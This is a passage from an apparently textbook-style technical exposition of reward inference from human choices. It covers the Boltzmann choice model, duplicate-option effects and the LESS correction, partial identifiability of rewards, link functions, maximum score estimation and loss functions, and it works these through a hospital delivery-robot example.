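The interval for pair A includes negative gaps, so the data are still consistent with reward functions that the majority inequalities exclude. For example, the weights (0.7, 1.5) fall outside the wedge because the weight on care is more than twice the weight on time saved. Under these weights, the second trip in pair A is slightly better, although the staff member rejected it eight times out of ten. The staff member's answers are only about nine times as probable under the fitted weights as under (0.7, 1.5).

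The same method gives intervals of about 0.42 to 2.90 for the weight on time saved and 0.46 to 3.40 for the weight on care. The answers are therefore good evidence that the staff member values both, but weak evidence about how much they value one relative to the other. The fitted weight on care is 16% higher than the weight on time saved, but that difference depends on one answer. If pair B had also split eight to two, the two weights would have been equal.

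### Why β and the scale of the reward cannot be separated

The formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so weights of (1.657, 1.927) with β = 1 give the same probabilities for every possible question as weights of (0.828, 0.963) with β = 2. We therefore can't tell from people's choices whether they care a great deal and choose carelessly or care less and choose attentively. Researchers usually fix β at 1 and let the weights absorb the scale. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though the data do not identify it, and that this matters when applying the model in a specific context.

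The scale of the rewards doesn't affect how trips rank for one person, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Problems arise when something besides β also fixes the scale. A designer might keep only the direction of the weights, by setting their length to 1, and also set β = 1. Weights at 45° then give gaps of only 0.71, and the model predicts that the staff member will pick the first trip 67% of the time in both pairs, well below the 80% and 90% observed. If β is free to vary, the best fit is 2.54, the length of the weights fitted earlier. A prior that favours small weights can conflict with an arbitrary β in the same way.

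Only a factor common to all the answers cancels out. If two people share a reward function but differ in reliability, their answers can reveal the ratio of their βs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a single fixed β as the standard approach and proposes varying β from answer to answer according to how reliable each one is likely to be, which reweights the data. Measuring a person's β in absolute terms requires questions whose rewards are already known, and Kaufmann and colleagues observe that such calibration is not feasible for most tasks. A wrong β can do real damage when an algorithm combines several kinds of feedback.

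### The sum over everything the person could have done

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula has two terms when a person compares two options, but for a demonstration it has one term for every trajectory the person could have produced. If a robot can take four actions at each step, there are about a million ten-step sequences and about 10³⁰ fifty-step ones. For a robot arm that moves continuously, the sum becomes an integral over a space of curves. Every term contains the reward function, so the algorithm must recompute the whole sum for each candidate reward.

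Jeon and colleagues list the approximations that researchers have used. Some replace the reward near the demonstration with a quadratic function, which makes the integral solvable. Others use importance sampling, which estimates the sum from a limited number of trajectories and corrects for how they were drawn. Another approach applies the formula to each action instead of each trajectory and replaces the reward with the best return available after that action. The sum then has only four terms, but the algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward to find those returns.

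Sampling causes a problem beyond ordinary estimation error. If an algorithm compares the demonstration with a finite list of trajectories, the result depends on which trajectories are on the list and on how many of them resemble each other.

### Duplicate options

Dividing the Boltzmann probability of option x by that of option y cancels the sum:

P(x) / P(y) = exp(β(r(x) − r(y))).

No other option appears on the right-hand side. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Luce started from it as an axiom.

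Suppose a delivery robot can reach a ward by a north corridor or a south corridor, and the two are equally good. The model predicts that a person will pick each half the time. Suppose we then add a second southern route that differs from the first only in keeping to the other wall. The model now gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, which raises the probability of choosing the south corridor from one half to two thirds, although nobody would expect people to change corridors for that reason.

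The prediction comes from the Gumbel derivation's assumption that errors are independent. The two southern routes get separate draws, so the south corridor has two chances of a favorable draw. In reality, a person who misjudges one southern route will probably misjudge the other in the same way. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* reports that, with three or more options, independent noise satisfies the axiom if and only if it is Gumbel. Changing the distribution while keeping the errors independent would therefore violate the axiom, but duplicates would still get extra draws.

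This distorts reward inference as well as prediction. Suppose there are three near-identical southern routes and one northern route, and a person with no preference between north and south goes north half the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model can match that frequency only if the northern route's reward is higher than each southern route's by ln 3, or about 1.10, so the algorithm would infer a preference for the north that the person does not have.

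### LESS

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this problem is unavoidable with trajectories. Luce's axiom was meant for separate, distinct options, whereas a robot's possible movements form a continuum in which some regions are much more crowded than others. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

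p(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here ξ is a trajectory, the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, and s measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. With two identical southern routes and one northern route, each southern route has a crowding of 2 and the northern route has a crowding of 1. Each southern route then has probability one quarter and the northern route has probability one half, so the duplicate no longer changes the south corridor's share.

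For trajectories that are similar but not identical, s is a bell curve that falls as their features move apart, and its width determines how close they must be to count as similar. If the curve is so narrow that no distinct trajectories count as similar, or so wide that they all count as equally similar, the crowding terms cancel and the model reduces to the Boltzmann model. The correction therefore only works at widths in between. Bobu and colleagues choose the width automatically by maximising a likelihood over a sample of trajectories. The printed criterion includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as the curve narrows, so an implementation would need to omit that term or set a minimum width.

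In a test of this idea, 77 people recruited online picked routes across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, plus a bad route that served as an attention check. This group went left 47.5% of the time. The other group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the original right route. The Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of this second group would go left, and LESS predicts that the share would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

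The second group had only 37 people, so failing to reject LESS is weak support for it. Bobu and colleagues also set the crowding by hand, at three for the right-hand routes and one for the left, so the study tested the grouping of similar routes but not the bell curve. The study is still good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, which missed by 18 percentage points in a very simple task.

Economists have an older correction for partial similarity, the nested logit model, in which the person first chooses a group of options and then an option within it. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, applies it to the classic case of a traveller choosing between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, all equally attractive. The probability of taking the car is 1 / (1 + 2^ρ), where ρ is the ratio of the scale parameters for the two stages. At ρ = 1 the car gets one third, as in the Boltzmann model, and as ρ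 approaches 0 its share approaches one half. Applied to the grid study, the same model would reproduce the observed 41% with ρ at about 0.24, much closer to complete grouping (ρ = 0) than to none (ρ = 1). But a free parameter can always fit one number, and the modeller has to define the groups in advance, which is difficult when there are no clear boundaries between trajectories.

Bobu and colleagues next examined whether the choice of model affects the inferred reward. They simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and ran inference with both. In both cases, inference worked better with the model that had generated the data, so the simulation favours LESS only to the extent that real people behave like LESS. It also shows how the Boltzmann model goes wrong. A demonstration in a crowded region has many good alternatives in the denominator, so the algorithm learns too little from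 it, and it learns too much from a demonstration in a sparse region.

In the last experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. The true rewards were unknown, so Bobu and colleagues measured consistency by repeating the inference with ten random samples of alternative trajectories and checking how much the posterior changed. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. A second task showed a similar trend, while in a third the models differed only at 1,000.

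When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations of a task, the Boltzmann model was more consistent than LESS. They explain that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann inference, so it gives the same answer each time. That answer could be consistently wrong, which the experiment could not check because the true rewards were unknown. LESS also depends on the features that define similarity. It still outperformed the Boltzmann model in another simulation where the robot lacked some of these features, but they advise caution about that result.

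### Near-duplicates in language-model data

Later work studies this problem in language models, where near-duplicates are easy to produce because one answer can be worded in many ways. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, on people's choices between responses to the same prompt. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two of three responses share the same content, which 60% of people prefer, while 40% prefer the content of the third. The majority splits evenly between the first two, so the responses are chosen 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices gives the third response the highest reward, even though most people prefer the content of the other two.

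They reproduced this with a real reward model. Responses to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize came from GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4, whose responses were usually more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that led it to pick its own responses about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response identified the preferred response in around 70% of test cases. When each training comparison instead contained one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

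Asking only for pairwise comparisons avoids this failure, since there is no third option to split the vote. But *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-duplicates can still change the fitted rewards when the comparisons come from people who disagree. A single Bradley-Terry model may not fit the answers of a mixed population, so the fit has to compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each response can have any reward, this compromise ranks responses by how often they win against a response drawn at random from the data.

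That average depends on what else is in the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer response X to Y, 80% prefer Y to Z, and 55% prefer Z to X. Y wins 60% of its comparisons on average and X wins 52.5%, so Y gets the highest reward. If the data also includes two reworded copies of Y, and people pick each copy over Y half the time, X wins 56% on average and Y wins 55%. X then gets the highest reward, even though people's preferences among X, Y and Z haven't changed.

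If all the answers come from one person who follows the Bradley-Terry model, enough data will recover the right gaps with or without duplicates. In that case, duplicates can affect the fit only through a regularisation term, which penalises large rewards.

Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles LESS. They represent each response as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. A response and its near-copy split one share, so adding copies barely changes the fit. In a case study, they used a language model to simulate three types of annotator judging descriptions of Paris. The standard fit gave the highest reward to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, it gave the highest reward to descriptions about art. The weighted fit hardly changed. They built the data to expose the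 problem and say it does not show how common such duplicates are in practice.

Both corrections require a measure of similarity between responses, which the choices do not provide. Halpern and colleagues make this point about the weighted fit, whose guarantee holds only relative to a chosen way of representing responses as points and measuring the distance between them. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together under that measure, and a method that treats them as copies would discount a difference that matters a great deal to the people choosing.

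## What unlimited answers can and cannot reveal

If the hospital's staff member answered each question a million times, we would know the probability of each pick almost exactly, and the wide intervals around the fitted gaps would nearly vanish. More than one reward function could still fit the answers perfectly. Reward functions are usually only partially identifiable, which means that unlimited data narrow them down to a set of candidates rather than a single one.

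*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions unlimited data cannot tell apart, for several common kinds of feedback. The paper treats each source of data as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns everything an observer could learn from unlimited data of that kind. For comparisons, f(R) lists the probability that the person picks each option. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of such data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The paper therefore describes each source by its invariances, the changes to a reward function that leave f(R) the same.

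They describe the use of a reward function in the same way. Let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute, such as the optimal policies in a particular building. The data are sufficient to compute g if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. The designer can then use any reward function that fits the data, without knowing which one is true.

### Comparisons with Boltzmann errors

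The theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, where behaviour continues forever and the discount factor γ is strictly between 0 and 1. The reward may also depend on the state the robot reaches, so we write it R(s, a, s′).

Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann model with a known β and compares every possible pair of trajectory fragments, including very short ones. By Theorem 3.8, the answers determine the reward of every transition that can happen. The proof uses an empty fragment, in which the robot does nothing and the return is zero. If the person prefers a single step to the empty fragment with probability p, the reward gap is simply the reward of that step, so

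R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

Only the rewards of impossible transitions, such as walking through a wall, can still take any value. Skalse and colleagues use the term "mask" for a change to the reward function that affects only a given set of transitions.

Theorem 3.9 covers the more familiar case in which the person compares whole trajectories that begin in one of the environment's starting states. The mask now extends to every transition the robot cannot reach from those states. A further change, potential shaping, also goes undetected. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and sets

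R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, let the hospital lift have a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. The robot then gains 9 for entering the lift and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step after entering, discounting reduces the loss to 9, so the two changes cancel. The changes cancel in the same way along any infinite trajectory, so its return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If the potential has the same value k in every starting state, every return falls by k and the differences between returns stay the same. Skalse and colleagues call this case k-initial potential shaping.

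Neither change affects which policy is best from the starting states. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that Boltzmann comparisons determine returns up to an additive constant and so completely determine the optimal policy.

That conclusion depends on which trajectories the person compares. If they see only short clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both returns equally, so the constant can't be inferred from their answers. This is harmless if the task never ends, because the change is then potential shaping. But if a delivery robot's task ends when it delivers, a reward of −1 per step makes it hurry, while a reward of +1 per step can make it avoid delivering. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that such rewards can have different optimal policies but produce identical preference probabilities. Theorem 3.8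 avoids the problem by including comparisons between a step and nothing, which many people would find hard to make.

### Comparisons without errors

If the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return, the answers reveal only the order of the trajectories by return. By Theorem 3.11, the order of whole trajectories does not change under k-initial potential shaping, a mask of unreachable transitions, or positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. In some environments, other changes to the reward function also preserve this order.

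For fragments, Theorem 3.10 gives lower and upper bounds on the ambiguity. Scaling and masks of impossible transitions always preserve the order of fragments. A change never preserves it if it reverses the ranking of two possible transitions or alters which possible transitions have zero reward. Whether other changes preserve the order depends on the environment, and Skalse and colleagues give an example at each bound.

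One example has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. This tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards and leaves only their overall scale undetermined. In the other example, the first step has a positive reward and every later step has zero reward, so the order of the fragments is the same whether the first step is worth 1 or 1,000.

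An order can thus contain cardinal information when returns are sums that overlap in useful ways. In the hospital example, where rewards are linear, error-free answers to a sufficiently varied set of pairs would likewise narrow the wedge of permitted weights to a single direction. Without such variety, the sizes of the gaps remain unknown.

Two reward functions might assign three outcomes rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10). Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so an error-free person would give identical answers under either. But suppose a robot can either secure the middle outcome, worth 1 under both, or take an action with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.8 under the first function and 4 under the second, so only the second favours it. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons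 may not be enough to find an optimal policy when the environment is random.

A person's comparisons of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories, can distinguish rewards that rank individual trajectories in the same order. A person with rewards of (0, 1, 2) is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes when the chance of the best is 50%. With rewards of (0, 1, 10), that chance is 10%. By Theorem 3.12, an error-free order over all lotteries determines the reward up to k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions. The theorem assumes that the person ranks lotteries by expected return, a standard assumption since von Neumann and Morgenstern.

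### Why errors can add information

Under the Boltzmann model, unlimited answers can distinguish the two reward functions without any lotteries. With β = 1, a person picks the best outcome over the middle one 73.1% of the time under (0, 1, 2) and 99.99% of the time under (0, 1, 10). Someone who never erred would pick the best outcome every time in both cases.

A person who makes mistakes can give us more information than one who makes none, if mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. Thurstone's scales relied on the same principle. If β is unknown, we also cannot recover the overall scale of the reward. Unlimited Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories then leave exactly the same set of possible reward functions as unlimited error-free choices between lotteries.

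*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) examines what a designer can achieve with preference data when the labels are unlimited and noiseless. Noiseless labels lack the errors from which a Boltzmann model would infer the sizes of the reward gaps between options.

The same contrast appears in demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator always acts optimally and takes every optimal action at least some of the time. By Theorem 3.2, another reward function R₂ fits this behaviour if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

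E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action. E is the average over possible next states S′, and Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under R₂. The other actions must fall short of Ψ(s), but they can do so by any amount. If an optimal robot never uses the wet corridor, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether the corridor costs one point or a thousand.

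A Boltzmann demonstrator occasionally uses the wet corridor, and an observer can infer the penalty from how often it does. By Theorem 3.3, the policy of such a demonstrator determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. For example, if a door sticks half the time, a reward of 4 when it opens and 0 when it sticks leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 2 in both cases, because the averages are equal.

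The difference matters when the environment changes. If a technician repairs the door so that it always opens, the action is worth 4 under one reward function and 2 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any expected reward in a new environment, as long as the probabilities of its outcomes have changed. Comparisons of finished trips avoid this ambiguity, because the person sees whether the door stuck. The ambiguity also disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

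### How many answers a large gap needs

These theorems assume unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for Boltzmann comparisons also rely heavily on the exact structure of the noise. The example with a reward of 10 shows how demanding the assumption of unlimited data is. The gap between the best and middle outcomes is 9, so the odds in favour of the best are e⁹ to 1, and the person chooses the middle outcome about once in 8,100 answers. With a thousand answers, there is an 88% chance that the person never chooses it. Maximum likelihood would then push the fitted gap to infinity.

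According to the earlier formula, a useful estimate of the log-odds, with a standard error of 0.5, requires about 20 answers if the gap is 1 and about 32,000 if it is 9. In practice, a direct comparison can show that a gap is large but not how large.

Intermediate options reduce the number of answers needed. If two other outcomes have rewards of 4 and 7, they divide the gap of 9 into three gaps of 3. About 270 answers to each of the three comparisons, or 800 in total, would then be enough to estimate the full gap with the same standard error of 0.5. But this method adds the log-odds from separate comparisons, and the sum equals β times the full gap only if the logistic function correctly describes the person's choices.

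### The curve behind the numbers

The link function turns a reward gap into a probability. The Boltzmann model has a logistic link. In the usual form of Thurstone's model, the person's impressions fluctuate according to a normal distribution, so the link is the cumulative normal curve.

In the hospital example, the logistic gap fitted earlier for pair B (90% picks) is 1.585 times the gap for pair A (80% picks). With a normal link, the ratio is 1.282 / 0.842 = 1.523. The fitted direction of the weights changes only from 49.3° to 49.0°.

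For rare errors, however, the choice of link has a much larger effect. Suppose a person picks the middle outcome over the worst 73.1% of the time, and picks the middle over the best once in 8,100 answers. Under a logistic link, the reward gap between the best and middle outcomes is 9 times the gap between the middle and worst. Under a normal link, it is about 6 times. If the worst outcome has reward 0 and the middle has reward 1, the best has reward 10 under the logistic link and roughly 7 under the normal link. A gamble with a 12% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, then has an expected reward of 1.2 or 0.84. Given the same answers, the robot should therefore choose the gamble over a certain middle outcome under the logistic link but not under the normal link.

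### When the link is unknown

Semiparametric methods estimate the reward without specifying the link. Economists developed them for binary choices, such as whether a commuter drives or takes the bus. For the hospital example, the table applies weaker and weaker assumptions about the link. It treats 80% and 90% as exact probabilities, as if there were unlimited answers. The gaps in pairs A and B are written a and b.

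| Assumption about the link | What the picks imply | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | b = 1.585a | 49.3° |
| Normal | b = 1.523a | 49.0° |
| Any increasing curve, the same for both pairs | b > a > 0 | 45° to 63.4° |
| A possibly different curve for each pair, with the better trip always picked more than half the time | a > 0 and b > 0 | 26.6° to 63.4° |

The third row leaves a wide range because the data contain only two pairs. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that a common but unknown link is much less of an obstacle when the options are rich enough. Suppose two candidate rewards explain the same answers by means of different links. Each gap under one reward must then be an increasing function m of the corresponding gap under the other. Gaps also add up, since the gap between X and Z is the gap between X and Y plus the gap between Y and Z. The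 function must therefore satisfy

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions that do so multiply their input by a positive constant. The two rewards therefore agree on the relative sizes of all gaps within a prompt. Kallus's theorem requires at least three responses to a prompt and a sufficient range of gaps across the data.

If a person picks each option in a ladder over the one below it at the same rate, the steps in reward are all the same size, whatever the link. Someone who could place eight options between the middle and best outcomes, with each step as large as the gap between worst and middle, would know that the upper gap is 9 times the lower one, not 6 times. The ladder can also test the link. If the person picks the higher option 73.1% of the time when the two are one step apart, a logistic link predicts 88.1% for two steps and a normal link predicts 89.1%. Distinguishing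 these predictions would take at least 4,000 answers.

Kallus adapts several older estimators to language models. One, based on Cosslett's 1983 work, finds the increasing curve that best fits the answers for each candidate reward, then compares the resulting likelihoods. Another, based on Han's 1987 work, skips estimating the curve and searches for rewards that assign larger gaps to pairs in which the person picked the first option than to pairs in which they picked the second.

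### Maximum score

The assumption of a common link fails if some pairs are harder to judge than others. Two trips may differ greatly in care but look similar on video, while a small difference in duration may be obvious. A pair in which people pick one trip 90% of the time then need not have a larger reward gap than a pair in which they pick one 80% of the time.

Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response*, analysed an estimator for this situation, which he had introduced ten years earlier. It assumes only that the person picks the better option more than half the time. The amount of noise and the shape of the link can differ from pair to pair. The estimator, called maximum score, picks the weights w that maximise

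Σ yᵢ sgn(w · Δᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the person picked the first option and −1 if they picked the second, Δᵢ is the feature difference, and sgn gives the sign of the reward gap. In other words, it maximises the number of answers that agree with the reward function, minus the number that disagree.

For the twenty answers, every direction strictly between 26.6° and 63.4° agrees with 17 answers and disagrees with 3, for a score of 14. The other three wedges from the constraint model score 2, −2 and −14. Maximum score therefore recovers the majority wedge without discarding the minority answers. But all directions inside that wedge are tied, and more answers to the same two pairs would not break the tie as long as the majorities stayed the same.

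New pairs would narrow the wedge. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, give two conditions under which the direction becomes unique: the features must not all lie in a lower-dimensional space, and at least one must vary continuously over the whole number line. Rosen and Ura (2024), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out that a real data set cannot meet the second condition by itself, because it has only finitely many points. They therefore define the set of weights that would remain possible if the observed feature values were the only ones, and provide a test that is valid for samples of any size.

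Maximum score also converges slowly. With continuous features, its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers. Estimators with a square-root rate need only four times as many. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced the sign function with a smooth curve, which speeds up convergence under additional smoothness assumptions. Kallus attributes the slow rate to maximum score's use of only the sign of each gap. Han's approach compares gaps with one another and has a square-root rate, but it requires a common link.

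Manski and Thompson measured how much accuracy the weaker assumption loses in simulations where the true direction was 45°. They compared maximum score with an ordinary logistic fit over 1,000 trials for each setting. In two sets of simulations where the noise varied strongly with the features, the logistic fit's typical error was 1.1 to 9.4 times that of maximum score. In the worst case under one of these noise patterns, the logistic fit's average estimate was about −7°, which gives one of the weights the wrong sign. When the noise was constant or varied only mildly, maximum score's errors were 1.2 to 3.8 times those of the logistic fit. Changing the shape of a constant noise distribution had little effect on the logistic fit. Assuming a logistic link is therefore fairly safe if all pairs are about equally difficult, but risky otherwise.

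Maximum score needs a linear reward to recover the weights. Kallus notes that if the link can vary from pair to pair and the reward can be an almost arbitrary function, the answers identify only the sign of each gap. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) then become indistinguishable again. The method in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) works within this limit by estimating only which of two trajectories is better and using that sign to improve the policy.

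### A separate constant for every prompt

Even with a known link, the data used to train language models leave one more freedom. Annotators normally compare two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. Add a number b(x) that depends on the prompt to every reward, and the gap becomes

[r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

When every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels, so it can take a different value for each prompt. Theorem 3.9 allowed only a single constant k because its comparisons include trajectories from different starting states, which correspond to different prompts here. A data set with ten thousand prompts therefore leaves ten thousand constants undetermined.

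Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood has a unique maximum if the reward of one reference action is known. For language models, this means knowing the reward of one response to each prompt. A researcher can set all those reference rewards to zero, but this convention adds no information about how good the reference responses are.

Suppose the two responses to a question about drug doses have rewards of 3 and 1, and two birthday poems have rewards of 2 and 0. Adding 100 to both poems' rewards would not change the probability of any answer. Such constants don't affect which response is best for a given prompt, and Kallus shows that they also cancel out of the optimal policy when training limits how far the model may move from its starting point. They do matter if someone uses the scores to compare prompts. A developer who keeps only responses that score above 50 would keep both poems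 if the 100 were added and neither if it weren't.

Ordinal data may not be enough to choose between two models that excel at different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which one model does better on a medical prompt where avoiding false statements is crucial. A record of wins doesn't show how large that advantage is relative to the other model's advantage on another prompt. The paper proves that no algorithm using only ordinal data can always select the most preferred of the available models. The prompt constants don't cause this problem, because they cancel when we compare one model's advantage on the first prompt with the other model's advantage on the second.

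The Boltzmann model infers the sizes of reward gaps from how often people agree, but to compare gaps across two prompts it must assume the same β for both. Suppose annotators pick the safer medical answer 60% of the time, because the error in the other answer is hard to spot, and the better poem 95% of the time. With β = 1 for both prompts, the inferred gaps are 0.41 and 2.94, so the gap between the poems is about seven times the gap between the medical answers. If β can differ between prompts, the choices determine each prompt's rewards only up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

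Comparisons across prompts could determine the constants. For example, an annotator might judge whether the answer about doses served its user better than the poem served the user who requested it. Under a Boltzmann model with a known β, connecting N prompts would require at least N − 1 such pairs, each judged enough times to estimate its reward gap.

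## How the loss selects among rewards

The results on unlimited answers describe what an ideal method could learn. Practical methods minimise a loss, and some losses discard information in the answers. Fitting a linear reward to the same twenty answers with two common losses can lead to opposite recommendations for a new pair of trips.

From here on, z is the reward of the picked option minus the reward of the rejected one, so a negative z means the reward function contradicts the answer. The table gives five losses as functions of z, with their values at z = −3 and z = 3.

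| Loss | Penalty ℓ(z) | At z = −3 | At z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 4 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 20.1 | 0.05 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | 16 | 4 |

The zero-one loss counts the answers a reward contradicts but ignores how badly it contradicts them. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the loss is therefore hard to optimise and cannot trade a small violation against a large one.

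The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches 1, and below that it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The logistic loss is the cross-entropy loss of the Boltzmann model with β = 1. When the gap is large and negative, it grows almost linearly, like the hinge loss. The exponential loss grows much faster, so a single mistaken answer can dominate a fit that uses it. At a gap of −5, the exponential loss is 148 and the logistic loss is 5.01.

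The squared loss is the only one of the five that penalises a reward for agreeing too strongly. That makes sense when the target is a measurement, but when people only pick one option over another, the target of 1 is just a convention. Wirth and colleagues describe how Gritsenko and Berenson (2014) instead turned preferences into a ranking and fitted each gap to the difference in rank. This method assumes that neighbouring ranks are always equally far apart.

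### Which losses come from a choice model

A loss comes from a choice model if it is the negative logarithm of the probability of a pick, apart from a constant. The probabilities of the two possible picks must add up to one, so the sum

e^(−ℓ(z)) + e^(−ℓ(−z))

has to be the same for every gap. For the logistic loss it is always 1. For the zero-one loss it is 1 + 1/e at every gap except zero, which corresponds to a person who errs at a fixed rate however large the gap is (flip noise). Multiplying the loss by a constant changes that error rate without changing which rewards minimise the loss, so the zero-one loss gives the maximum likelihood fit for any flip rate below one half.

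The other three losses fail the test. For the hinge loss, the sum is 0.74 at a gap of 0 and 1.14 at a gap of 1, so no model of a person's picks has the hinge loss as its negative log-likelihood. It is better understood as a way to enforce the constraint model's inequalities when they conflict.

### The best gap for a split answer

Suppose a person picks the first option with frequency p, and let z now be the first option's reward minus the second's. The average loss is

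p ℓ(z) + (1 − p) ℓ(−z).

The expected zero-one loss is 1 − p for any positive gap and p for any negative gap, so when p is above one half, every positive gap minimizes it.

Under the hinge loss, the average loss for a gap z between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p − 1)z, which falls as z rises if p exceeds one half. Beyond z = 1, the loss on majority answers stays at zero while the loss on minority answers keeps growing. The average loss is therefore lowest at a gap of exactly 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

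The remaining losses are smooth, so setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

Logistic: z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Exponential: z = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

Squared: z = 2p − 1.

Minimizing the exponential loss gives the same reward gap as a Boltzmann model with β = 2, although the loss is not that model's likelihood. The two methods agree only when the reward is free to match every choice frequency. If the reward has to compromise between pairs, the exponential loss gives far more weight than the likelihood does to the answers that the reward contradicts most.

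### Five fits to the twenty answers

The two weights can produce any combination of gaps in pairs A and B, so both pairs can have their best gap at once under each loss. Gaps of a and b require the weights w₁ = (2a + b)/3 and w₂ = (a + 2b)/3.

The last two columns are for a new pair of trips with feature difference (−9, 8). The first trip saves nine units less time than the second and takes eight units more care.

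| Loss | Gap in A | Gap in B | Weights | Direction | Gap in new pair | Better trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | Any positive | Any positive | Whole majority wedge | 26.6° to 63.4° | Either sign | Undecided |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 45° | −1 | Second |
| Squared | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.667, 0.733) | 47.7° | −0.13 | Second |
| Logistic | 1.386 | 2.197 | (1.657, 1.927) | 49.3° | 0.51 | First |
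| Exponential | 0.693 | 1.099 | (0.828, 0.963) | 49.3° | 0.25 | First |

The zero-one loss leaves the same wedge as maximum score does. The hinge loss picks one point in that wedge, but the point doesn't depend on how large the majorities are. It would still be (1, 1) if both pairs had split six to four.

The first trip in the new pair is better if the weight on care is more than 9/8 of the weight on time saved. This ratio is 1.10 in the squared fit and 1.16 in the logistic fit, so only the logistic fit ranks the first trip higher. With twenty answers this disagreement means little, because the standard error of the gap between the two trips under the logistic fit is about 3.6, seven times the gap. But the two losses would still disagree with unlimited answers at the same frequencies.

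They differ because each uses a different link between gaps and frequencies. The squared loss sets z = 2p − 1, which amounts to assuming that the probability of a pick is (1 + z)/2. This formula gives valid probabilities only for gaps between −1 and 1. If one trip saves two units more time and takes two units more care than another, the squared fit gives a gap of 2.8, which implies that the staff member would pick the first trip 190% of the time.

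### Penalties in the early constraint methods

Before the logistic loss became standard, methods based on inequalities differed mainly in how they penalised violations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* favours rewards that give the observed policy the widest margin over the alternatives. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so this rule has no maximum unless the rewards are limited. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the method caps the rewards and, when no reward in the chosen form makes the observed policy optimal, penalises violations instead of forbidding them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a further penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours functions that are non-zero in only a few states.

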